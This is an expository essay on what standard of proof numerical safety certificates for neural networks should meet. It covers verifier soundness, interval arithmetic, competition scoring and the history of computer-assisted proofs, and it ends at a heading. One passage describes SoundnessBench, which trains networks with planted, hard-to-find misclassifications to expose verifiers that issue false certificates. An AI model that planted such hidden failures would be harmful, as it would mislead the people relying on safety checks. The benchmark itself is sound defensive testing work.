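# What standard of rigor numerical safety certificates for AI should have to meet

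## What a numerical safety certificate claims

A numerical safety certificate is the output of a computation that someone offers as evidence that an AI system, usually a neural network, has a stated property on every input in some region. The property might be that an image classifier keeps its label when a camera adds a little noise, or that a model of a power grid never proposes a flow far beyond a line's limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a contest in which thirteen programs that produce such certificates competed over 3,618 problems, on networks of up to 138 million parameters.

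It can be unclear what a numerical safety certificate entitles anyone to believe, because the same sort of program can produce two kinds of result that are both called certificates. Some are proofs in the full sense, while others record only that a computer searched for a failure and found none.

### From a network to an inequality

A neural network in its basic form turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input z by a fixed table of numbers W (the weights), adds a fixed list b (the biases), and applies a simple function φ (the activation) to each result. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) writes this step as a = Wz + b, followed by φ(a). Most verification work assumes the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear activation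 such as the ReLU, the layers would reduce to a single linear formula.

A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 units in six layers. It takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and returns five scores, and the lowest score determines the advisory. Anyone with the network file can quickly compute the scores for any single input, but a safety property concerns all the inputs in a region.

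To state one, pick the region, D, and write the requirement as a single number f(x) that is positive exactly when the network behaves acceptably at x. The safety property is then:

f(x) is positive for all x in D.

Several requirements fit the same form, since f can be the smallest of several numbers.

The standard example is the robustness of an image classifier. Suppose a network gives a photograph the scores 2.1 for "cat", 1.4 for "dog" and less for everything else. Let f(x) be the score for "cat" on image x minus the highest score for any other class, so that f is 0.7 for the photograph. Let D contain every image that differs from the photograph by at most a small ε in each pixel value. If f is positive throughout D, no change of that size can alter the label. D usually contains far too many images to check one by one. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers,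 and if each may move up or down by at most two brightness steps, there are up to 5^3072 images, a number with 2,148 digits.

The term "top class" is ambiguous, because researchers sometimes measure the margin from the true label and sometimes from the label the network gave. In deployment nobody has the true label, so a certificate can only mean that the network's answer stays the same. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which would be certified everywhere but useless.

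### What a verifier can answer

A verifier is a program that tries to establish a safety property and answers yes, no or unknown. A "no" should come with a counterexample, an input in D at which f is zero or negative, which anyone can check by running the network once. A "yes" has no such simple check. To establish one, the verifier usually computes a lower bound, a number that f cannot fall below anywhere in D. If the bound is positive, the property holds. (The simplest way to get a bound is interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers.) If the bound is negative, it may just be loose, so the verifier cuts D into smaller pieces and tries again on each. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes this process as ending when every piece has passed or one counterexample is found. The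 problem is NP-hard, meaning roughly that every known method can take impractically long in the worst case, so the verifier may have to stop early and answer "unknown".

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A verifier is sound if every property it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true property.

Anyone relying on a certificate needs the verifier to be sound, whether or not it is complete. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound because it never issues a certificate, and Murray calls such a certifier vacuous. A program that tries some inputs and answers "yes" whenever none of them fails is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, because it will find no failures if there are none. But it will also answer "yes" for many false properties. Completeness means that the maker of a safe network can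 obtain a certificate, but it gives a reader no reason to trust one.

A certificate is false if the property it certifies does not hold. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a toy network with two classes that gives the scores [0, 0] at the input 0. The scores are tied, so an arbitrarily small change to the input can change the answer. An existing certifier, written by other researchers, still certified that output as robust at every radius. The margin there is 0, which is one reason the definition should include the word "positive".

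Soundness belongs to the verifier and falsity to the single certificate. An unsound verifier can be right a thousand times running.

### One function that deserves a certificate and one that does not

Real networks are too large to check by eye, so it helps to have two functions small enough to settle by hand. Both live on D = [0, 1], the numbers from 0 to 1. The first is

f(x) = x² − x + 0.26.

Completing the square gives f(x) = (x − 0.5)² + 0.01. This proves that f is positive on all of D, with a minimum of 0.01 at x = 0.5.

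The second function is the first with a narrow notch cut out of it:

g(x) = f(x) − max(0, 0.02 − 40|x − 0.5034|).

The subtracted term is a triangular spike centred at x = 0.5034. It is 0.02 high and falls to zero 0.0005 away on either side, so f and g are identical beyond that distance. At the centre, f is about 0.01001, so g is about −0.00999. g is negative from roughly 0.50315 to 0.50365, an interval about 0.0005 wide, and positive everywhere else.

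The notch may look contrived, but a network can contain one cheaply, because the triangle is a sum of three ReLU units:

40·max(0, x − 0.5029) − 80·max(0, x − 0.5034) + 40·max(0, x − 0.5039).

All three units give zero to the left of 0.5029. The first unit then makes the sum rise with slope 40, reaching 0.02 at 0.5034. The second changes the slope to −40, and the third brings the slope back to zero at 0.5039, where the sum is also zero. The sum stays at zero after that. At x = 0.6, for example, the units give 0.0971, 0.0966 and 0.0961, and 0.0971 − 2 × 0.0966 + 0.0961 = 0. A ReLU network cannot compute x² exactly, since its graph consists of straight pieces, but fifty units reproduce f on [0, 1] to within 0.0001. Adding the notch takes only three more, so it can't be detected from the size of the network.

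In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately built real-world counterparts, training 26 networks to misclassify particular inputs chosen in advance and to behave well around them. They kept only the 206 planted failures that a heavy search failed to find, even with one standard attack run for 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. On two networks they examined more closely, the hidden failures lay on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest input with a correct answer, which is about the scale of the notch in g.

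Zhou and colleagues then ran four established verifiers on problems where the correct answer was known to be "no", and three of the four issued false certificates. On one network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each certified all nine planted failures in one of their two modes. The 2023 version of a third tool, Marabou, certified 19 out of 20 on a pair of small vision transformers. Zhou and colleagues traced the nine false certificates to a software library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared. Its code for one kind of layer relied on an assumption that did not hold for these networks. The developers have since fixed the code. The underlying method was sound on paper, but a proof that a method is sound does not cover the program that implements it.

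### "None found", "rare" and "none"

People who have examined a system and seen nothing wrong tend to say that no failure was found, that failure has probability at most p, or that no failure exists. These claims are very different, and g separates them.

"No failure was found" describes a search, and it is true of g after any search that misses the notch. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) reports that evaluators examined ChatGPT in great detail for several months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its public release.

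"Failure has probability at most p" describes a function together with a distribution of inputs. If x is drawn uniformly from [0, 1], g fails with probability about 0.0005, so "g fails with probability at most 0.001" is true and provable. The bound may not hold for other distributions, and someone who chooses x deliberately can make g fail every time. The distribution can also change without malice. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention, after which human drivers, now used to such cars, start driving more aggressively around them, so the old failure rate no longer applies.

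The claim "no failure exists" does not refer to a distribution, and it is the only one of the three claims that a single bad input always refutes. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) uses this property to distinguish certified robustness from empirical robustness. A report that a classifier withstands attack on 90% of test images already allows for failures, so finding one more does not contradict it.

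If no failure exists, the weaker claims follow. When there are finitely many inputs, a small enough bound p on the probability of failure also proves that no failure exists, because even one bad input would make the probability exceed p. But the p required is too small to establish in practice. For the 5^3072 images around one photograph, all equally likely, it would have to be below 10^−2147.

A proof that failure is impossible is slightly stronger than a bound of 0 on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues put proofs and probability bounds at the same level of their scale of verifiers, treating a proof as the case where the bound is 0. But an event with probability 0 can still be possible. For example, the function (x − 0.3)² is positive at every point of [0, 1] except x = 0.3. A uniformly random x has probability 0 of landing on that point, but an adversary can choose it.

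A certificate can also be probabilistic because it relies on a sample. In randomized smoothing, a popular way to certify large classifiers, the system adds random noise to an input many times and answers with the class that comes up most often. The method then uses the vote shares to calculate a radius within which that answer cannot change. The certificate covers every input within the radius, so it has the form "no failure exists". But the vote shares are estimates, and an unlucky sample can make the certificate false. Cullen and colleagues therefore distinguish high-probability certificates from exact ones. Here p is the chance that the certificate itself is false, not the chance that a random input fails.

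The rules of the 2026 competition have a single category for answers that a property holds, regardless of the evidence behind them. Most entrants compute bounds. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, includes a method for larger networks that its developers say gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox, a one-person entry, samples the network, pushes the most extreme samples further by optimisation, and reports that the property holds if the range of outputs it has seen contains no violation. Its own description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition puts them in the same category as proofs.

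The scoring is reasonable for a contest, but it does not distinguish a proof from a good guess. SobolBox gave 204 certificates based on sampling, and the organisers counted only two incorrect results against it, including any missing counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which aims at actual proof, had 94 incorrect results. This does not show that sampling is safer. SobolBox entered half as many benchmarks, and for most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false certificate is penalised only if somebody produces the counterexample. The penalties are also lenient. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so a tool that guesses still gains points if fewer than one in sixteen of its answers is shown to be wrong.

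### Rounding

So far f and g have been functions on exact real numbers. Computers mostly work in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and double precision 53.

Szász and colleagues give an example with only two operations, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The exact answer is 1, but single precision gives 0 because just above 2^24 (16,777,216) it can represent only every second whole number. The computer therefore rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216 before subtracting. Double precision can represent 16,777,217, so it gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

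The same rounding can make a program violate a safety property. In exact arithmetic, adding 2^24 to f and then subtracting 2^24 gives f again, which is positive on all of [0, 1]. In single precision the result is 0 at every input, because f never exceeds 0.26 there and the sum rounds to 2^24. A certificate that the exact function is positive would be correct, but the program would violate the property everywhere. Rounding can also corrupt the verifier's own arithmetic, so soundness about the exact function (theoretical soundness) and soundness about the network as it runs (practical soundness) have to be established separately.

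This risk does not arise for f and g when they are computed in the ordinary way. Their values stay below 1, where single-precision errors are well under a millionth, and f stays at least 0.01 above zero. If a verifier gets these two functions wrong, the mistake is in its reasoning.

A usable method must certify f and refuse g. A method that refuses both is safe but useless, and one that certifies both issues a false certificate for g. Even the right answers are little evidence that a method is reliable if it reached them by luck. A search that happens to test a point between 0.50315 and 0.50365 will refuse g, but the same search would have certified g if the notch were 0.001 further along. We therefore need to ask which methods certify f and refuse g, and what justifies their answers.

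## How interval arithmetic turns a computation into a proof

Ramon Moore developed interval arithmetic in the 1960s to track computational errors, and since the 1980s mathematicians have used it to prove theorems they had been unable to prove by hand. It certifies f but not g, and the reasoning in both cases is short enough to check by hand.

### The rules and the inclusion property

Write [a, b] for all the numbers from a to b. The rules for combining two intervals are:

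[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] × [c, d] = [smallest of ac, ad, bc, bd; largest of ac, ad, bc, bd]

Subtraction pairs opposite endpoints, because a difference is smallest when the first number is smallest and the second is largest. Multiplication requires all four products of the endpoints, because multiplying by a negative number reverses order. For example, [−1, 2] × [3, 4] = [−4, 8]. Dividing by an interval means multiplying by the interval of its reciprocals, which works only if the divisor does not contain 0.

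If x lies in one interval and y in another, then x + y, x − y and xy lie in the intervals that these rules give. A longer formula is a sequence of such steps, so its final result has the same guarantee. If we put a box X of inputs into a formula for f, the resulting interval contains f(x) for every x in X. Tucker (2005), in *Validated Numerics for Pedestrians*, calls this inclusion property the fundamental theorem of interval analysis.

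One evaluation therefore covers infinitely many inputs. If finitely many boxes cover D, and the interval for each box has a positive lower endpoint, then f is positive on all of D. Checking f only at the points of a grid would not prove this, because f could be zero or negative between them.

### Rounding outward

On a computer, the ends of an interval usually need rounding too. Outward rounding means rounding the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval can only grow. Take 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in single precision, where ordinary rounding gave 0 instead of 1. With outward rounding, the sum becomes [16,777,216, 16,777,218], and subtracting 2^24 leaves [0, 2], a wide interval that contains the correct answer, 1.

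A program must also enclose constants in intervals. The number 0.26, for example, has no exact binary form, so unless the program replaces it with a tiny interval that contains it, the proof will be about a slightly different function. In *Computer-Assisted Proofs I*, Rump (2004) attributes to the error in converting 0.1 to binary a Patriot missile failure in which 28 soldiers died.

Since 1985 the IEEE 754 standard has specified how processors round up and down. Rump stresses that this gives a mathematical guarantee for every possible pair of operands. Most software libraries for functions such as the sine give no such guarantee. They may still return a wrong result even after hundreds of millions of test cases without a large error.

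### Certifying f and refusing g

We first evaluate f(x) = x² − x + 0.26 on the single box [0, 1]. The square lies in [0, 1], subtracting x gives [−1, 1], and adding 0.26 gives [−0.74, 1.26]. This interval is correct because it contains the true range, [0.01, 0.26], but it doesn't establish the sign of f because it includes both negative and positive numbers.

Now cut [0, 1] into 128 equal boxes of width 1/128. On the box from a to a + 1/128, the lower end of the result is

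a² − (a + 1/128) + 0.26 = f(a) − 1/128.

Since f(a) is at least 0.01, each lower end is at least 0.01 − 0.0078, or about 0.002. All 128 lower ends are positive, so f is positive on [0, 1]. Rounding errors in double precision are far smaller than 0.002, and outward rounding accounts for them anyway.

A program can do this with less work by splitting only the boxes that fail. The box [0, 0.25] passes without being split, because the computed interval for f has a lower end of 0.01. Only near 0.5 do the boxes need to be as narrow as 1/128. Repeated halving proves that f is positive using 37 boxes.

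For g, 127 of the 128 boxes pass just as they did for f. The exception is the box from 0.5 to 0.5078, which contains the notch and evaluates to about [−0.018, 0.018]. Even a tighter evaluation could not certify this box, because g(0.5034) is about −0.00999 and the inclusion property guarantees that the result contains that value. If the box is split further, some piece still contains 0.5034, so the program can never issue a false certificate for g, no matter how narrow the notch is.

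Interval arithmetic can also prove that g is negative somewhere. After twelve halvings of [0, 1], the interval computed for g on the piece from 0.50317 to 0.50342 has an upper end of about −0.0007, so g is negative throughout that piece. Tucker ran a harder version of this test on a function that is close to 1 almost everywhere but dips to −1 at x = 0.5. In the most extreme case, the function is negative only on a stretch about 0.0000017 wide, some 300 times narrower than the notch in g. An interval program searching from −5 to 5 located both edges of the dip to within 10^−10.

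### Why intervals overestimate

The single box failed for f because x appears twice in x² − x. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent, so it allows for x² being 0 while x is 1. For the same reason, x − x evaluates to [−1, 1] on [0, 1], even though it is always 0.

The result therefore depends on how we write the formula. The form (x − 0.5)² + 0.01 contains x only once, and on the single box [0, 1] it gives exactly [0.01, 0.26] if the program has a rule for squares. If the program instead multiplies [−0.5, 0.5] by itself using the general rule, it gets [−0.25, 0.25] for the square, and the proof fails again.

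Lanford (1987), in *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Analysis*, gives an example where interval overestimates accumulate. Suppose each number in a sequence is the previous one minus a tenth of itself. After 100 steps, the true value has shrunk by a factor of nearly 40,000. But if a program computes x − 0.1x with intervals, any initial uncertainty grows by a tenth at each step and is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. Computing 0.9x instead removes the problem. Lanford knew no general rule for finding good forms, beyond doing as many cancellations as possible algebraically before running the program.

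Networks are prone to this problem because every unit in a layer uses the same inputs. For example, when the notch is written as three ReLU units, the three terms cancel exactly to the right of the notch, but on a box of width h interval arithmetic returns [−80h, 80h] for their sum. With 128 boxes that is [−0.625, 0.625], an error larger than f itself, which never exceeds 0.26.

Smaller boxes reduce the excess roughly in proportion to their width. A better formula can make it shrink with the square of the width. The mean value form starts from the value at the midpoint m and adds a bound on how far f can move from there:

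f(X) lies inside f(m) + f′(X) × (X − m),

where f′ is the slope of f. For our f, nine equal boxes are then enough, while the direct formula needs 101. Taylor forms extend the idea by using more derivatives and an interval that bounds whatever is left over.

Subdivision takes far more computation as the number of inputs grows. Cutting each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network into 128 parts gives 34 billion boxes. Cutting each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image just once gives a number of boxes that is 925 digits long. The proof would still be valid, but it would require too much computation to finish.

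### Lanford's proof

Oscar Lanford published the first proof of this kind in 1982. It concerned conjectures by the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum about a numerical pattern that many different systems follow on their way to chaos. The central step was to show that a certain equation has a solution, where the unknown u is a whole function:

u(x) = u(u(u(1)·x)) / u(1), with u(0) = 1.

Any reasonable numerical method found what looked like a solution. Proving that a solution existed was surprisingly difficult, because even a very accurate approximate solution may have no exact solution nearby.

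Lanford rewrote the equation so that a solution is a function that a certain operation Φ leaves unchanged. He then took an approximate solution u₀ and a small radius ρ, and reduced the problem to two inequalities. First, for any two functions within distance ρ of u₀, Φ must shrink the distance between them to at most k times what it was, for some fixed k below 1. Second, Φ must move u₀ by no more than ρ(1 − k). If we apply Φ repeatedly, starting from u₀, the first step covers at most ρ(1 − k), the next at most k times that, and so on. The steps add up to at most ρ, so the sequence stays within ρ of u₀ and converges to an exact solution there.

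To check the inequalities, the program had to compute with boxes of functions. Lanford described each box by lower and upper bounds on the first N Taylor coefficients, plus one bound on the sum of the sizes of the rest. Procedures for adding, multiplying and composing these boxes followed from ordinary interval arithmetic. One inequality had infinitely many cases. Lanford checked the finitely many early ones by detailed computation and covered all the later ones with a single crude estimate.

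Lanford found u₀ with ordinary, unproved numerical work. This doesn't weaken the proof, because whether the two inequalities hold for u₀ doesn't depend on how he found it. Henri Epstein later proved, without even a calculator, that a solution exists, which is good independent evidence that Lanford's computer-assisted result was correct on that point. Interval methods are still used for similar problems. *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems* (2026), for example, applies them to a trajectory that joins two equilibria.

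### Tucker's proof that the Lorenz attractor exists

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a crude model of the atmosphere with three variables, whose rates of change are:

x′ = −10x + 10y

y′ = 28x − y − xz

z′ = −(8/3)z + xy

In simulations of the Lorenz equations, nearly every trajectory approaches the same butterfly-shaped set, where neighbouring trajectories soon separate. But a simulation can't rule out that they all eventually settle into a stable loop, perhaps one too long to notice. Stephen Smale included the question in a list of problems for the twenty-first century, and Warwick Tucker soon answered it. *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (Tucker, 2002) gives the full proof.

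Tucker studied where trajectories cross the horizontal plane z = 27. The return map R takes a point on this plane to the place where its trajectory next crosses the plane from above. The program had to show three things:

- R maps some region N of the plane into itself, leaving aside a line of points whose trajectories run into the origin and never return.
- Each point of N has a cone, meaning a range of directions, and R carries the cone at each point into the cone at the point where it lands.
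- Repeated application of R stretches small displacements in those directions at an exponential rate.

The existence of N shows that trajectories stay trapped, but they might still all approach one stable loop. The stretching rules this out, because displacements near a stable loop shrink. Tucker (2013), in *The Lorenz attractor exists*, calls both "open conditions" and describes them as perfect for interval methods. An open condition holds with some room to spare, so an enclosure that is slightly too wide can still establish it. By contrast, the function x² − x + 0.25 touches 0 without going below it, and a program using that formula would split boxes forever without proving that the function is never negative.

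The program built N starting from one square, 1/128 on a side. It computed an enclosure of everywhere R could send that square, added every square the enclosure touched, and then did the same for the new squares. It also carried the cones along, and if a cone arrived too wide to fit inside the cone of the square where it landed, the program widened that square's cone and computed again. When there was nothing left to add or widen, N and the cones had the required properties. The program stopped with 7,260 squares, which covered half of N, and the other half followed from the symmetry of the equations.

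To enclose R, Tucker's program moved each square through space in short steps. An ordinary simulation computes the velocity at one point and assumes it stays the same for the whole step. Tucker's program instead computed an interval for the velocity over a box large enough to contain the entire step, and it rounded outward, so the result had to contain every true trajectory.

These enclosures tend to grow even when the true set is shrinking. When the flow rotates a rectangle, the program must draw a larger upright rectangle around it, and after many rotations most of the enclosure is empty space. Tucker limited this growth by splitting any rectangle that exceeded a preset size and following the pieces separately. He called this partitioning probably the most fundamental idea in the whole program.

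The method fails near the origin, where the velocity approaches zero and a trajectory can stay for any length of time. Tucker therefore replaced step-by-step computation with hand analysis inside a small cube around the origin. A change of coordinates makes the motion there almost linear, with explicit bounds on the error, and the program used the resulting formulas to compute where each rectangle leaves the cube.

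The computation also unexpectedly found regions where R shrinks the relevant directions, by a factor of up to about eight. The accepted geometric model of the attractor assumed that R stretches them everywhere. Tucker therefore needed a second program to show that trajectories make up for the shrinking elsewhere. It proved that R stretches displacements by a factor of at least 2.79 between successive visits to a region around the line that leads to the origin. The factor has to exceed 2 because that line can cut a small segment in two. If the segment more than doubles in length between cuts, the larger piece keeps growing until it spreads across the attractor.

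The main run took about 100 hours on 20 workstations.

### The bugs, and what Immler re-established

Tucker's programs contained errors. Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, reports that Tucker found and fixed some bugs himself. Immler gives two references for this, one of them from 2000, so at least some of the bugs were apparently known before the full proof appeared in 2002. The theorem still held, but interval arithmetic had not prevented the bugs.

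*A Numerical Study of the Lorenz and Lorenz-Stenflo Systems*, a doctoral thesis, recomputed the same kind of data with a different method and supported Tucker's conclusion. Fabian Immler wrote a new solver in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (software that checks every logical step of a proof down to the axioms). The solver comes with a formal proof that its enclosures contain the true return map and its derivative. It also replaces plain intervals with affine arithmetic, which overestimates less because it tracks some of the links between quantities.

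Immler's solver confirmed the trapping region, the cones and the stretching factors. It needed about 132 hours of processor time, while Tucker's program needs 30 on a modern computer. Since the two programs use very different algorithms, a bug in Tucker's is unlikely to have made the numerical results false.

But Immler did not verify the whole theorem. His formal proof assumes the analysis near the origin, which takes up more than 24 pages of Tucker's article. He also did not formalise the last step, from the numerical bounds to the existence of a chaotic attractor. In an online discussion started by Roberts (2019), Immler said that verifying the analytical part would be completely novel. Even the verified part relies on a compiler and on an unverified translation of the solver into executable code.

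### What interval arithmetic does not protect against

The inclusion property guarantees each interval operation, but not the program that uses those operations. Suppose the loop over our 128 boxes skips the one from 0.5 to 0.5078. Every interval the program computes for g is correct and has a positive lower end, so it certifies g without having checked that box. Formal verification can catch such mistakes, and it is spreading to ordinary numerical code. Bryant, Huerta y Munive and Foster (2025), in *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL*, proved four standard algorithms correct, including gradient descent, the basic method for training networks.

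The guarantee also fails if the computer's arithmetic is faulty. Rump notes that until the 1980s, the Univac 1108 mainframe computed 16,777,216 − 16,777,215 as 2. A program that takes its exponentials from a library without proven error bounds has the same weakness, because a single interval that misses the true value can invalidate every result computed from it. Rump concedes that every computed proof assumes the hardware, software and operating system work correctly, and adds that human brains can fail too.

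An interval computation proves only the inequalities it was given. Lanford's proof also needed an argument that his two inequalities imply that a solution exists. He saw some advantage in this clean separation of reasoning from mechanical checking, since a reader can follow the argument without repeating the computation. For the Lorenz attractor, human readers still have to check much of the corresponding argument. For a network, an interval proof that f is positive on D is no evidence that f and D describe safe behaviour correctly.

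## How mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs

When Lanford published his proof in 1982, mathematicians had been arguing for six years about whether a computer could supply part of a proof. The argument began with the four-colour theorem, because nobody could read the computations in its proof. Those computations sorted through finitely many cases and involved no rounding, so they did not need interval arithmetic.

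### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border always have different colours. Francis Guthrie guessed this in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but Percy Heawood pointed out a mistake in it eleven years later. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, finished a correct proof using about 1,200 hours of computer time.

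Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, explains the strategy. Suppose some map needs five colours, and take one with as few regions as possible. Call a cluster of neighbouring regions reducible if any four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to the cluster, perhaps after some swapping of colours. This smallest map can't contain a reducible cluster, because we could remove the cluster, four-colour the smaller map that is left, and extend the colouring to the whole. So to prove that four colours always suffice, it is enough to find a list of reducible clusters such that every map must contain at least one. Appel and Haken published a list of 1,482 such clusters.

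Appel and Haken showed by hand that every map must contain a cluster from the list, and used a computer to check that each cluster is reducible by going through the possible colourings of the ring of regions around it. A cluster of four pentagons has a ring of six regions, with 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen extend to the cluster directly and the other fifteen do so after colour swaps, which a patient reader can confirm. A ring of fourteen regions has 199,291 colourings. Appel and Haken estimated that a person would need about five years of full-time work to check the output for one of the harder clusters.

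Haken presented the proof in Toronto that summer to a packed hall. One listener expected a great ovation but heard polite applause. Wilson also tells of a department head who refused to let Appel and Haken meet the graduate students. The mathematician Ian Stewart objected that the proof gave no reason why the theorem is true.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and see that each step follows. Nobody can do that for the reducibility tests, which we believe because a computer reported the result. He concluded that our evidence for the theorem is partly experimental, and that accepting it as proved means widening the notion of proof. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace how philosophers brought Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments into this dispute, and argue that some of the alleged problems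 disappear if the distinction is read differently.

Tymoczko was right that running a program gives evidence about a machine. But a person's report of having checked a proof is also evidence about what happened on one occasion, and someone working through hundreds of pages of cases can make mistakes too. Ted Swart, who had come close to proving the four-color theorem with Frank Allaire, pointed out that computers, unlike people, don't get tired.

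The part of Appel and Haken's four-color proof done by hand turned out to be harder to trust than the part done by computer. It used 487 rules and about 10,000 cases. *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (Thomas, 1998) reported that, as far as Thomas knew, nobody had independently verified all of it. The most thorough attempt was a master's thesis by Ulrich Schmidt, who checked about 40 percent of the first of the proof's two papers in a year. Schmidt found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct. Appel and Haken published this and other accumulated corrections in a 1989 book.

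Robin Thomas and three colleagues tried to check the proof, gave up after a week and spent a year finding a new one. Their proof needs 633 clusters and 32 rules, and it uses a computer for both parts. They published the programs. Two of Thomas's students verified the computer work, one by writing a separate program in a different language, and a student in another group confirmed both parts with independent programs. Thomas conceded that nobody had proved the compiler correct or the hardware infallible, but he thought a person was far more likely to go wrong over that many cases than every machine was to make the same error.

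Repeated runs of the same code answer the worry about hardware, but Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research objects in *Formal Proof* that they are weak evidence, because they cannot reveal programmer error, the most common cause of "computer" error. Independent programs are better, though two programmers can misread the same definition. Gonthier wanted a proof that the code was correct, and in 2000 he used the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) to produce one for part of the new program. This showed that the code met its specification, but not that the specification was right. Gonthier saw no way to settle that except by formalising the whole theorem, which he finished doing in 2005.

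In the formal proof, Gonthier showed that whenever a certain procedure returns "true" for a cluster, the cluster is reducible. Coq then runs the procedure on each of the 633 clusters. A single run can cover 20 million cases, which the proof does not write out for the reader to check.

None of this addressed Stewart's complaint, and people have kept looking for a more illuminating argument. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports the latest proof, fifty years after the first.

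### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The pyramid fills π/√18 of space, or about 74 percent. Thomas Hales, then at the University of Michigan, and his graduate student Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. They reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to about 5,000 candidates and eliminated these by computer. This time the computation involved real numbers, so rounding mattered, and the programs used interval arithmetic with Taylor forms.

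Szpiro (2006) describes the review in *Proving the Proof*. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, was uneasy about the computer's role, but the journal had already accepted a shorter computer-aided proof in topology, and he invited the paper after consulting the other editors. There was reason for caution, since most mathematicians do not accept a 100-page proof of the same conjecture that Wu-Yi Hsiang published in 1993. Most journals use one to three referees, but MacPherson appointed a dozen, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth of the Rényi Institute in Budapest.

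The code, with its inputs and outputs, took up three gigabytes, too much for anyone to inspect. The referees instead ran consistency checks, reconstructed the thinking behind each step, and studied the assumptions and logic behind the programs. They held seminars that lasted whole academic years. In July 2002 Fejes Tóth reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was sound. They had found no errors, but could not be sure without checking every line of code. MacPherson wrote to Hales that the referees would never be able to certify the proof, "because they have run out of energy". He wondered whether a clearer manuscript would have helped. The referees had received five separate papers whose notation and definitions did not quite agree.

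However careful the referees were, they reported only that a search had found no failure. Their verdict also added little confidence, since most mathematicians were already confident that the conjecture was true before anyone wrote a program.

The *Annals* printed a shortened version of Hales's proof in 2005, and another journal published the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. The *Annals* editors had planned to attach a note warning that proofs of this kind may be impossible to review in full, but Hales found the note unsatisfactory. He recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that the editors issued a general policy at the time of publication.

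### What the journals require

The *Annals of Mathematics*' *Editorial Board* page carries the policy, which applies to computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important" theorems. It sets these conditions:

- Referees check the human part of the proof, which reduces the original problem to one a computer can handle, in the traditional way.
- They may not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors dealt with each source of error.
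- For round-off, the editors' example is to eliminate it by interval arithmetic, as Tucker had done for the Lorenz attractor.
- For programming errors, it is to minimise them through "transparent surveyable code" and consistency checks.
- For errors by the machine itself, it is to minimise them through redundant calculations.
- The authors hand over the code, its documentation and its output, and the journal keeps all of these on its website.

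The policy's verbs are accurate. Interval arithmetic can eliminate round-off error because the inclusion property is a theorem. Nothing in the policy eliminates programming errors, and the editors only ask authors to make them unlikely. The editors offer all three techniques as examples, so authors may use others.

Tymoczko wanted a proof to be "surveyable" by a person, but the editors apply his word to the code. They want an interested person to be able to check readily that it is "essentially operating as claimed", without having to follow the run. This is a sensible compromise, since a program of a few hundred lines may generate billions of steps. It also means accepting less certainty, because a reader can understand what a program essentially does and still miss a wrong index in one branch. Gonthier's objection applies to redundant calculation, because repeating a run on a second machine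 guards against a faulty processor, but catching a programmer's mistake takes a second program.

Other bodies have adopted looser rules. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) start from the principle that experts must be able to validate any proof, and that independent researchers should be able to examine all relevant calculations. The guidelines recommend complete descriptions of algorithms, access to software, and a stable place to store code, and add that source code may be important when authors use custom programs or less standard packages. They do not cover round-off or hardware, and they leave each research community to set its own standards.

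The London Mathematical Society's *Computer Aided Proofs* (2024) is closer to the *Annals* policy. Authors must state in the main text where and how they used the computer, and make all the code available with proper comments. The policy also uses the phrase "transparent surveyable code", defines it in nearly the same way, and lets reviewers skip the line-by-line check. But it requires only "efforts" to minimise errors such as round-off, does not mention interval arithmetic, and does not require the calculation to be repeated. Unlike the *Annals*, it does not restrict computer-assisted proofs to exceptionally important theorems.

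### Flyspeck

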